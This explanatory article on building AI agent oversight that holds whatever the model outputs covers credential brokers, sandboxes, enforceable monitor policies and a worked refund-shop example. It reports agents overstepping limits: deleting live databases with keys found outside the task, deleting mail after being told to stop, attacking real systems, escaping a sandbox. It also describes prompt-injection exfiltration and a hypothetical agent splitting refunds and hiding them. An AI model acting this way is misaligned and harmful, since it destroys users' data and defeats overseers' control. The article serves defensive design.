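# Designing agent oversight so its guarantees do not rest on the model behaving well

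## Agents, oversight and two kinds of guarantee

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its outputs cause actions in other systems. For example, an agent with access to a mail account can send the emails it drafts instead of leaving that to the user. Companies use agents to write and run software, query databases, process invoices and sort correspondence, often with nobody watching each step. Agent oversight means limiting what an agent can do, requiring approval for serious actions, observing what it does, and stopping it when something goes wrong. Its designers have to decide how far it should depend on the model behaving well. Training and instructions can make a model tend to avoid harm. The software, permissions and people around the model can also make it unable to do certain kinds of harm, whatever it outputs.

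### One tool call, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text, and other software has to act on what it produces. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, its documentation for developers who build on the Claude models, that "The model never runs anything on its own." AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, describes the same arrangement for the models it hosts. The software that acts on the text is called the harness. It runs the model in a loop, gives it context and carries out its tool calls, which are structured requests in which the model names a tool and supplies the inputs.

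Suppose a sales manager asks an agent how many customers cancelled in March. The harness sends the model the question and a list of available tools, including one that queries the customer database. The model replies with a tool call, which contains the name of the query tool and a database query as its input. At this point the query is only text, and nothing has happened outside the model. The harness then extracts the query from the reply, connects to the database and sends it. The database identifies the connecting account, checks that it may run this query, runs it and returns a number. The harness adds the number to the conversation and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies with plain prose, which is the manager's answer.

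Connecting to another system requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves its holder may use that system. The database in the example checks the credential and the query. It has no access to the manager's question or the model's reasons, so anyone who presents the credential can do everything the account permits. In a careful deployment, the harness holds the credential and the model never sees it. Many deployments instead store keys in configuration files that the agent's own commands can read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent met a login error halfway through a task and began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens.

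The sandbox matters once a tool runs code. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside can reach. A coding agent typically has a tool that accepts any command a programmer could type, and without a sandbox that command may run with all the powers of the person who started the agent. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, OpenAI warns that the harness does not itself provide isolation, which depends on the execution environment and the controls around it. OpenAI also advises that the affected system should do its own authorisation check, separately from any check upstream.

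A tool call therefore passes several points at which something other than the model can intervene. The harness can drop the call or hold it until a person approves. The sandbox can block the connection. The database can reject the credential, or accept it for reading but not for deleting. Each of these components can also log what the agent attempted, and an operator can stop the agent by halting the loop and withdrawing the credentials.

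### How agents go wrong

The simplest failure is a mistake by the agent, with no attacker involved. The Russian trade-press report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes one such case, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

In other mistakes, the agent understands the task correctly but exceeds its authority in carrying it out. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both fall within the agent's payment rules, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. Anthropic classes such overeagerness separately from honest misreadings. For the purpose of setting boundaries,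 the two belong together, because in both the agent is pursuing the user's goal but is wrong about its limits. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2 per cent of test runs.

Prompt injection happens when a third party writes text that a model is given as data but follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The risk is greater with an agent, because it can act on what it reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude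 Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but the agent forwards the messages. The attacker only needs to be able to email the victim, and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

Misalignment means that the model pursues aims its operators did not intend. It can occur without an outsider's involvement or any misunderstanding by the agent. Actual incidents are harder to classify than this definition suggests. In 2026 Claude models attacked real computers during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be closed. According to the security company Sophos, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and the model treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. That sounds like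 a mistake, but Anthropic judged the actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. It also found that one of its models still took offensive actions after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real.

Someone retraining the model would need to settle that question, but someone configuring the network would not. If the exercise environment had contained no route to the internet, the attacks would have failed on either reading. Similarly, in the case of the destroyed database, a command that deletes a table is the same string of characters whether the model is confused, following a stranger's hidden text, or trying to cause damage. A check that looks only at the request and the credential therefore works without knowing the motive. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* applies this reasoning to credentials. A credential that never enters the sandbox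 cannot leak out of it, whether the attempt comes from a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. By contrast, a filter that looks for injected text does nothing about an agent that misreads its task on its own.

Rules that apply regardless of motive have two drawbacks. A rule against deletion also blocks deletions the user wanted. Such rules also don't prevent harm from permitted actions. For example, the invoice agent's unwanted renewal could satisfy every payment rule.

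### The substitution test

A claim about an agent's safety can rest on how the model tends to behave or on how the system is built. These two kinds of claim are easy to confuse because people state them in the same words, such as "The agent will not alter the customer database."

A dispositional guarantee holds only if the model tends to behave in a certain way. An architectural guarantee holds for every possible output of the model, including outputs that have never appeared in testing and that its developers would consider absurd, as long as specified parts of the surrounding system work.

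A thought experiment called the substitution test distinguishes the two kinds of guarantee. In it, an adversary replaces the model and writes all of its outputs. The adversary sees everything the model would see, can make any tool calls in any order with any inputs, and can write anything to the people who read the agent's messages. The harness, the sandbox and the affected systems stay as their engineers built them. The guarantee is architectural if the property still holds, and otherwise rests at least partly on the model's disposition. The test doesn't assume that the actual model is hostile. The adversary covers mistakes, injection and misalignment because it could write any output that any of them could cause.

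Suppose an agent's instructions forbid it to touch a database, but the harness holds a working credential and will use it on request. An adversarial agent can ignore the instruction and issue a deletion. The harness passes the request on, the database accepts the credential, and the records are deleted. The instruction was a dispositional guarantee because it depended on the model obeying it, and that would still be true if the model had obeyed it ten thousand times in a row.

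In the other deployment, no credential for the database is within the agent's reach. The adversary issues the same deletion and the database rejects it. The adversary will then look for another route, such as a forgotten key in a configuration file, a second tool that queries the database through its own account, or a colleague who might paste in a password if asked. Each of these routes puts a credential within the agent's reach, if only indirectly. The property passes the test only once the designer has closed them, so "no credential" is a claim about the whole deployment and is much harder to establish than it sounds.

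A widely reported accident from February 2026 had the first of these structures. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was far larger, and according to SmarterArticles, the instruction to wait seems to have been lost while the software was condensing the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting mail and continued after she told it to stop. With a read-only mail credential, the agent could still have lost the instruction, but it could not have deleted anything. It could also still have made its suggestions, since those required only reading.

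### Where the trust goes

By definition, an architectural guarantee holds "provided stated parts of the surrounding system work". Those parts are the trusted base, which security engineers call the trusted computing base. It consists of the hardware, software and people whose failure could break the guarantee. "Trusted" here means that the designer has to rely on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy.

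When the agent has no database credential, the trusted base includes the database's login check, the administrators who create accounts, the place where the real credential is stored, and the sandbox that keeps the agent's code away from that place. It does not include the model. The architectural guarantee has therefore moved the designer's trust to other components, and the designer may still have to trust a great deal.

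In the cybersecurity exercises, one of those components, the network configuration, was set up incorrectly. A prompt stated that there was no internet access, but that statement could not make up for the error. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since made a hardened sandbox the default for such exercises. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's own interface, and the access keys are kept outside the sandbox.

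A component can also work as designed and still let the harm through. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran code in a virtual machine, and a proxy that Anthropic had written let traffic out only to approved addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on its list. Data still went only to approved addresses, but that guarantee was weaker than the one users cared about.

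Moving trust out of the model helps mostly because people can examine code such as a login check more easily. A login check is a small piece of code that gives the same answer to the same request. Engineers can read, test and repair it, but nobody can read through a model's billions of numerical weights in that way. Older software also has the advantage of having been tested by attackers for years. Anthropic found that standard isolation software held up across its products, while flaws appeared in its own newer additions. The long-standing ideal in security engineering for the component that does the checking is the reference monitor, which checks every request, resists tampering and is small enough to verify.

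The condition still needs watching, because an agent can itself exploit flaws in the trusted base. Anthropic reports that during external testing, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but while the flaw existed, any guarantee that relied on the sandbox to protect those files was void.

### What training and instructions can do

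No amount of training can turn a disposition into an architectural guarantee. This is true almost by definition under the substitution test, because the adversary replaces the model and all its training. It also follows from how language models work. David C explains that a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data, only one stream of text from which it predicts what comes next. An operator's rule enters that stream as more text, and other text can outweigh it. Training changes how likely the model is to follow the rule, but it doesn't remove any output from the set of possible ones. AWS concludes in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* that limits on access belong in deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning, because a model cannot reliably enforce a boundary on itself.

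The change in likelihood can still be very large. On a benchmark of injection attacks that the security firm Gray Swan built from public competitions, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases with one attempt and 1.0 per cent with fifteen. For browser agents, The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with its product safeguards across 129 test scenarios.

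Gray Swan also trained an adaptive automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. It succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40. With additional probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions, it still succeeded in 18. Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, which is fair, because real attackers seldom get to practise on the deployment they mean to attack and every failed attempt risks exposing them. But attackers can partly make up for having fewer attempts at each agent by targeting many agents. If an injected email had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on any given agent, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one success across a thousand agents would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

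A designer should therefore want both boundaries and good dispositions, for different jobs. OpenAI says that advisory checks, such as a second model reviewing the first one's actions, should never be the only protection against effects that must not occur automatically. Good dispositions matter most for the actions that the boundaries allow. For example, when an agent pays invoices within set limits on amount and payee, only the model's judgement prevents a foolish payment.

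## Stating what must hold whatever the agent does

The first design task is to list the effects that must not happen, rather than the commands the agent must not run, because the same command can be harmless at one time and damaging at another. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes an agent that uploads a status report to an outside website, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, and then runs the same upload command again, which leaks the inventory. A rule that the inventory must not leave the company forbids only the second upload, whereas a rule about the command would have to allow or forbid both.

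Safety engineers draw up such lists using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the losses an organisation cannot accept and works back to the actions and omissions that could cause them. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand recommend STPA for agents in their May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They favour it because security problems in agent systems often come from the way components interact, and an engineer who inspects each component separately will miss them.

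### The refund agent

As an example, an invented online shop receives 400 refund requests a day, averaging £30. An agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, and decides whether the shop owes a refund. If so, it calls the payments service to pay it. The agent then replies to the customer. The payments service is separate software with its own rules for unattended refunds, meaning those that no member of staff has approved. It pays these refunds only to the card that paid for the order, up to £50 each and £15,000 a day in total.

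Granting every request on an average day would cost £12,000, so the £15,000 daily cap leaves some room for busy days. If the agent went wrong and made 10 refund calls a second, each for £50, the shop could lose £1.8 million in an hour without the cap. With it, the service would stop paying after 300 refunds, or 30 seconds, and the shop would lose £15,000 that day.

The shop's list of forbidden effects might then read as follows:

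- Unattended refunds exceed £15,000 in a day.
- A refund goes to a card other than the one that paid.
- The agent changes or deletes order records.
- One customer's personal data reaches another customer or an outsider.
- The agent changes any of the limits on itself.

The list omits "The agent pays a refund the shop doesn't owe." The shop would like to prevent such refunds, but they are left out because nothing outside the agent can reliably identify them.

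### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI proposes three measures for judging how much harm a deployment could do. The reachable surface is the systems and data the agent can get into, what it can do there, and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the security controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about before a person or system independent of it has to make a decision, such as whether to approve the next step.

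The refund agent's reachable surface is customers' messages, order records, the refund call and outgoing replies. Its effective blast radius is £15,000 a day in undeserved refunds, plus any personal data it could put in a reply.

The maximum completed effect is £15,000 only if somebody has to look at one day's refunds before the service releases the next day's allowance. If the allowance renews itself at midnight, an agent that starts just before midnight can pay out £30,000 in about a minute, and over a four-day holiday weekend it can pay out £60,000. In either case the maximum is more than the £50 for a single refund, because nobody has to decide anything between one refund and the next.

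Adding an approval step may reduce only part of the harm. OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Having a person approve each reply limits what the agent can send. But by then the agent has already read the sensitive records, which might leak through another permitted path. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what an agent can read and what it can send. For the shop, that could mean showing the agent only the order under discussion instead of the whole customer database.

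### Which agent to design against

The designer also has to decide how bad an agent to assume. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published in January 2026 by NIST, the US government's standards body, divided the new risks into three groups: attacks through data, including prompt injection; models in which someone has planted a backdoor; and uncompromised models that still do harm, for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives. The designer can work with four cases.

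A mistaken agent pursues the right goal but gets a fact or a limit wrong. In *RFC AI Agent Security*, a group of Princeton scholars told NIST that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even without an adversary. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's roundup of the replies to NIST, reports that they argued critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent. At 400 requests a day, that would mean a mistake every two and a half days at the lower figure and about every 250 days at the higher one, with no limit on how large each mistake could be.

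An injected agent acts on instructions from someone who has no right to give them. A customer could end a complaint with text telling the agent to refund their last twenty orders. The six agencies describe a similar case inside a company, where an employee asks a software-patching agent to install an update and also to "clean up" the firewall logs. The employee isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with more authority than the person directing it.

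A misaligned agent may look for gaps in the rules. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as the adversary. It assumes the model knows every rule and how the checks work, can split a forbidden goal into innocent-looking steps, and will try to rewrite the rules. A mistaken refund agent might run into the £50 limit and give up, but a misaligned one would request £49 many times and might also hide what it had done. The six agencies warn that some AI systems have given false information or concealed their intentions.

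In the fourth case, an attacker has taken over the agent's harness or its fellow agents. The substitution test doesn't cover this, because it leaves the harness as its engineers built it. An attacker who controls the harness can use every credential it holds and skip every check it makes. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop's £50 limit would survive a compromised harness because the payments service, rather than the harness, enforces it. If the shop runs several agents, the cap should apply to its whole account, because three agents with separate allowances of £15,000 could lose £45,000 between them.

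The substitution test covers the first three cases, so a designer doesn't have to choose among them. It also covers planted backdoors, because they too act through the model's outputs. The designer does have to decide whether to cover the fourth case, which takes the extra work of moving checks into systems that the harness cannot alter.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly", which is slightly weaker than assuming they are hostile, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. A strict reading might rule out the refund agent, since it moves money. The shop would have to argue that its caps make the task low-risk.

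The guidance also lists both kinds of guarantee as best practices without distinguishing them. Its recommendation that agents consider how far to trust their data sources depends on the model's judgement, while its recommendation to keep agents where they cannot write to the logs does not. A deployer therefore has to apply the substitution test to each item.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents to NIST that agents bring novel security threats, that these threats are a barrier to adoption, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute counted more than 80 substantive comments. It reports that Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all argued for at least one deterministic layer of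 enforcement outside the model, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security software, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But other filings cited adaptive attacks that got past defences against injection and jailbreaks more than 90 per cent of the time, which is a good reason for such a layer whoever argues for it.

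### Writing the guarantee

Each guarantee should have the form "For every output of the model, if these components work, this effect does not occur." The shop's first one might read:

> Whatever the model outputs, unattended refunds do not exceed £15,000 in a day if the payments service applies its daily cap, its clock is right, and the agent has no other way to send money.

Such a sentence can be wrong in several ways. It may name an effect other than the one that matters, as when Anthropic's proxy correctly limited traffic to approved addresses and a user's files still reached an attacker. The list of components may be incomplete. In the shop's case, it should also include the staff who can raise the cap, because an agent could write to them and ask. The sentence may also contain a condition on the model that reads like a condition on the system. "If the agent submits its refunds through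 the payments service" is a condition on the model, because an adversarial agent would use another route if it had one.

*Tether* shows how many components an oversight guarantee can depend on. The system, built largely at Google DeepMind, runs each of an agent's commands in a temporary layer over the file system. It holds back outgoing traffic and records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or a network connection. It infers the command's effects from these records. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

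Sistla and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the full policy and can issue any terminal command, which amounts to the substitution test. Their trusted base contains the operating system kernel, the tracing layer, the driver for the temporary file layer, the network proxy, the software that infers effects, and the tools for Lean, the language they use to write and verify policies. They exclude kernel attacks and sandbox escapes.

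On two benchmarks of coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3 and 5.0 per cent of the harmless runs. It cannot trace in detail what happens inside a database or a background service, although it can block such interactions altogether. It also cannot stop an attack that breaks no rule about files, privileges or network traffic and is harmful only because of what it means. A designer who relies on such a system should write these limits on its scope into the guarantee.

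### What a monitor can enforce

Some guarantees have the right form but no monitor could enforce them. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) establishes the limit for mechanisms that watch the steps of one running system and stop it when its next step would violate the policy. These mechanisms include reference monitors, firewalls, and the payments service's check, which refuses the offending step and lets the agent carry on. Such a monitor can base its decisions on what has happened so far, but not on what the system will do later or would have done on another occasion.

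Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies of the form "this never happens". Every execution that violates such a policy reaches a point after which nothing can repair the violation. Formally, let σ be an execution, a possibly endless sequence of steps, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. A policy P is a safety property if, for every σ that violates P, there is some i such that σ[..i] followed by any continuation τ also violates P.

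A monitor evaluates each execution by itself. It cannot allow a violation on the assumption that later steps will make up for it, because the system might stop before taking them. If it rejects an execution, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Every rejected execution therefore contains a definite point after which no later steps could make it acceptable, as the definition requires.

The daily cap of £15,000 fits because once the shop has paid £15,001 in unattended refunds in a day, nothing that happens later can change the fact that it exceeded the cap.

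A monitor can't enforce the policy "Every customer who returns goods eventually gets a refund." Suppose a customer returned a pair of shoes on Monday and has received nothing by Friday. The agent has not yet broken the policy, because it could still pay on Saturday. The same is true on every later day, so the monitor never detects a violation. Stopping the agent would only make the refund less likely. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid for a service. A monitor can block everything the seller does except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

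*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the result to agents, using the policy that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A mechanism that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this policy, but a gate that must immediately allow or block an irreversible payment cannot. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may block one that would have been confirmed.

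"Every customer gets a refund within 14 days" is a safety property, because there is a definite moment when the shop has broken it. But a monitor still can't enforce it, because it can stop the agent but not the clock. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody should wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later built this distinction into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The shop can still meet its deadline by other means. For example, a separate program could send staff a list of every return that has gone unpaid for ten days.

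An agent that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces any weaker one it implies, and the strictest policy forbids everything. The shop's guarantees would all hold if the payments service rejected every refund, so they are not evidence that the agent is useful.

The monitor must also be able to work out whether a step breaks the rule. Ray separates exact checks from fallible judgements. A transfer cap needs only addition and a trusted clock. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires recognising personal data, which no program does perfectly. Whether the shop owes a refund is also a fallible judgement, so it isn't on the list of forbidden effects.

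Replacing an exact check with a judgement can block many legitimate tasks. Ray had 23 models score 132 short instructions, of which 35 were attackers' goals and the rest legitimate tasks. When he calibrated one of them, Gemma-2-9B, to miss at most 10 per cent of the attacks, it missed about 1 per cent and blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate tasks. Calibrating on so few attacks forces a cautious threshold, so a larger sample might lead to fewer legitimate tasks being blocked. A shop that wanted a similar certificate would also have to collect examples of attacks first.

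Policies on where information may flow are another exception, because whether a system has leaked a secret depends partly on what it would have done in other runs. Monitors can only enforce stricter rules instead.

### Why checking each step is enough

A proof by induction shows that no sequence of permitted refunds can end above the cap, however long the sequence or clever the agent. The proof uses an invariant, a statement about the system that stays true after every step.

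Let sₙ be the total, in pounds, of the day's unattended refunds after the agent's n-th request. The invariant is sₙ ≤ 15,000.

1. At the start of the day the shop has paid nothing, so s₀ = 0 and the invariant holds.
2. Assume that it holds after n requests, so that sₙ ≤ 15,000. The agent now requests a refund of r pounds, where r is more than 0 and at most 50.
3. If sₙ + r is more than 15,000, the service refuses. The total does not change, so sₙ₊₁ = sₙ ≤ 15,000.
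4. Otherwise the service may pay. If it does, sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + r, which the check has just shown to be at most 15,000. If it refuses for some other reason, the total again stays the same.
5. In every case the invariant holds after request n + 1. It therefore holds after any number of requests.

The proof works for any sequence of amounts, no matter who or what chose them, so the cap passes the substitution test. Wu and colleagues prove the same result for any set of rules that a program can check against the system's current state. The proof depends on four premises, and an attacker who cannot exceed the cap while they hold will try to make one of them false.

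The starting state must be safe. If the running total starts the day at zero even though the agent has already paid refunds, the true total can exceed the cap.

Every relevant action must pass through the check, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. The shop's payments service counts card refunds, but if the agent can also issue gift vouchers through another system, their value is not counted in sₙ.

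The agent must not be able to change the rules or the state they refer to. If it could edit the cap, reset the running total or change the service's clock, it could make the check pass at any time.

Finally, what the system does must match what it checked. Two £50 requests might arrive together when the total stands at £14,950. If the service checks both before recording either, both pass and the total becomes £15,050. This could easily happen at 10 calls a second, so the service must handle requests one at a time. A mismatch in units would be worse, because if the check read an amount as pence and the bank read it as pounds, the agent could pay out a hundred times the cap. Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that checks and actions match, and they describe translating open-ended language into formal rules as an unsolved problem.

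The check also needs to keep track of earlier transfers, because a check that looks at each one separately can approve every part of a forbidden transfer that has been split up. In one of their experiments, six models tried to get a forbidden transfer through, for example by splitting it into smaller ones. Their check kept a running state, and they report no successful attacks and no wrongly blocked transfers. They present the tests as illustrations of the mechanism rather than as statistical evidence. The shop's £50 limit applies to each call separately, so an agent could pay out £15,000 by making 300 calls.

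The proof also doesn't show whether the invariant is worth having. The shop could prove just as rigorously that refunds never exceed £15 million a day, so someone still has to choose a good rule. McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, made the same objection to a well-known model for military computer systems. The model's supporters pointed to a theorem that Bell and LaPadula had proved about it, and McLean showed that the same theorem could be proved for models that were obviously not secure.

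### What each control assumes about the model

The table sorts ten controls that the shop might use, starting with those that assume nothing about the model.

| Control | What it assumes about the model | What else has to work |
|---|---|---|
| £50 limit on each unattended refund | Nothing | The payments service's check |
| £15,000 daily cap | Nothing | The check, the running total and the clock |
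| Refunds only to the original card | Nothing | The service's record of who paid |
| Read-only access to order records | Nothing | The database's permissions, and no other credential within reach |
| Network connections only to the shop's own services | Nothing | A network rule outside the sandbox, and services that don't pass data on |
| Staff approval for refunds above £50 | Its description of the case does not mislead the approver | The service's hold on unapproved refunds, and attentive staff |
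| A second model that reviews each refund | It does not write text that fools the reviewer | The reviewing model's judgement |
| A filter for injected instructions in customers' messages | It behaves well when nobody is manipulating it | The filter's ability to recognise attacks |
| An instruction to pass doubtful cases to staff | It recognises doubtful cases and reports them | Staff who respond |
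| An instruction to refund only returned or faulty goods | It obeys, and judges each claim correctly | Accurate order records |

Staff approval belongs in the middle because it combines two claims. The first, that the service pays nothing above £50 without approval, holds whatever the model outputs. The second, that staff approve only refunds the shop owes, depends on what staff see. If they see only the agent's summary, an adversarial agent can mislead them. The instruction to refer doubtful cases to staff is weaker still, because it lets the agent decide when to involve them. The six agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

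The controls at the bottom of the table still matter for every refund below the caps. If a tenth of the £12,000 refunded on an average day went to people who were owed nothing, the shop would lose £1,200 a day, or £438,000 a year, without reaching a cap.

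## Letting the agent use credentials it never holds

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a mismatched credential. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a key that would let it, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway, which hosted the database.

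Crane had created that key to add and remove web domains. The agent's instructions included a rule against irreversible commands in git, the version-control program, unless the user asked for them. As worded, that rule arguably didn't cover a deletion through Railway's interface. Either way, it was only text in a prompt, and the key worked for anyone who presented it.

Crane wrote his account the next day and got part of it wrong. He believed that the recent backups were gone too, leaving only a three-month-old copy. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway later reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered all the data, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane also wrote that every Railway key effectively gives full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower keys, which cover a single workspace, project or environment, and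 explains that the key involved here had the widest scope, covering everything in the account.

Railway knows its own permissions better than a customer does, so Abdelwahab's account is the more reliable one. He also concedes that the process for creating keys did not make the right choice obvious. Crane's complaint is still partly valid, because the narrower keys limit which projects the holder can touch but not what it can do in them. A key for the live project could presumably still have deleted the live volume.

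Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that customers can now undo such deletions within 48 hours. That would have let PocketOS reverse the deletion, but the agent would still have had a key to the whole account. A designer can instead let the agent use credentials without ever holding them.

### The confused deputy

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open only for approved visitors. Ordinary file permissions work this way, because the operating system allows or refuses a program's request to open a file based on the account the program runs under. An agent that runs under a developer's account can therefore read any key the developer has left in a file, without presenting a credential.

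*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example of what goes wrong. It tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates other programs, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so engineers gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

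The compiler had one authority from its engineers and another from the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications needed more than two. By the time Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable permission token that names a resource and allows a stated use of it. The compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it, so typing its name would have no effect.

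The refund agent has the compiler's problem if it holds a general key to the payments service. Suppose a customer asks about order 7730 and adds, "Refund order 7731 as well." The agent's key would authorize that refund even though the customer supplied only an order number. If the harness instead gives the agent a token meaning "refund up to £50 on order 7730", the agent can't refund order 7731 because it has no token for that order. However, the harness must choose the order from the customer's login. If the agent can get a token for any order number it asks about, the customer's message can again determine which orders it refunds.

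Miller and colleagues warn that tokens make confusion avoidable but not impossible. A program that tries every token it holds until one works may still gain access with a token meant for another purpose, and Cursor did something similar when it searched for a credential that worked. They also point out that a token that is just a string of characters can be sent anywhere data can. This is a problem for a language model, because everything it produces is text and it can paste a token into an email or a web request. Ideally, then, the string the agent handles should be useless to anyone who copies it.

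### A brokered call, step by step

A credential broker is software outside the sandbox that holds the real credentials and adds them to requests it has checked. The agent gets only an opaque handle, a string that stands for a permission and reveals nothing about the credential behind it. Microsoft built one for its cloud-repair agent, Azure SRE Agent, whose generated code runs in a virtual machine separate from the harness. Suppose the agent has corrected a configuration file and needs to upload the change to a code repository.

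1. The agent runs git's usual upload command. Git asks for a credential in its normal way and receives a handle. Microsoft did not have to rewrite git or the other tools.
2. Git sends the upload with the handle in place of the credential. The request reaches a proxy outside the virtual machine.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the tool call now in progress. A handle from an earlier upload fails.
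4. It checks the destination. A handle for one repository does not work for another, even on the same website.
5. It checks the operation. Permission to upload to one branch of the repository does not include permission to administer the repository.
6. It checks that the agent has not already used the handle.
7. If every check passes, the proxy puts a real, short-lived credential into the request and sends it on. This credential never enters the virtual machine's files or memory, the tool's output or the model's context.
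8. When the request finishes, the handle stops working. Sending it again produces no new credential, and the real one soon expires.

The destination check has to be this precise because a thief would want to use a stolen GitHub credential on GitHub, a site the agent must be able to reach. A list of approved websites would include GitHub, so it would not block the thief.

If the proxy and the virtual machine work, the credential stays secret even when an adversary writes the agent's outputs, so its secrecy passes the substitution test. The adversary would gain nothing by publishing the handle or saving it for later, but could still make the one upload that the handle permits, with any contents. Microsoft reports no attack tests of the proxy, so the argument that it is secure relies on its design.

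The design has a long history. Miller and colleagues describe giving someone access to a forwarder that relays messages to a resource, instead of direct access to the resource. The owner can later stop the forwarder, which disables every copy of that access.

### What a stolen credential is worth

The table compares a key with a handle for the refund agent. It shows the most the shop could lose if an attacker stole each credential and made 10 refunds a second at £50 each, with the £15,000 daily cap in force. The figures exclude the extra day's allowance an attacker could get by working across midnight.

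| Stolen credential | Calculation | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Payments key valid for 90 days | 90 × £15,000 | £1,350,000 |
| Payments key valid for one hour | Cap reached after 30 seconds | £15,000 |
| Payments key valid for one minute | Cap reached after 30 seconds | £15,000 |
| Payments key valid for ten seconds | 100 × £50 | £5,000 |
| Handle for one refund | 1 × £50 | £50 |

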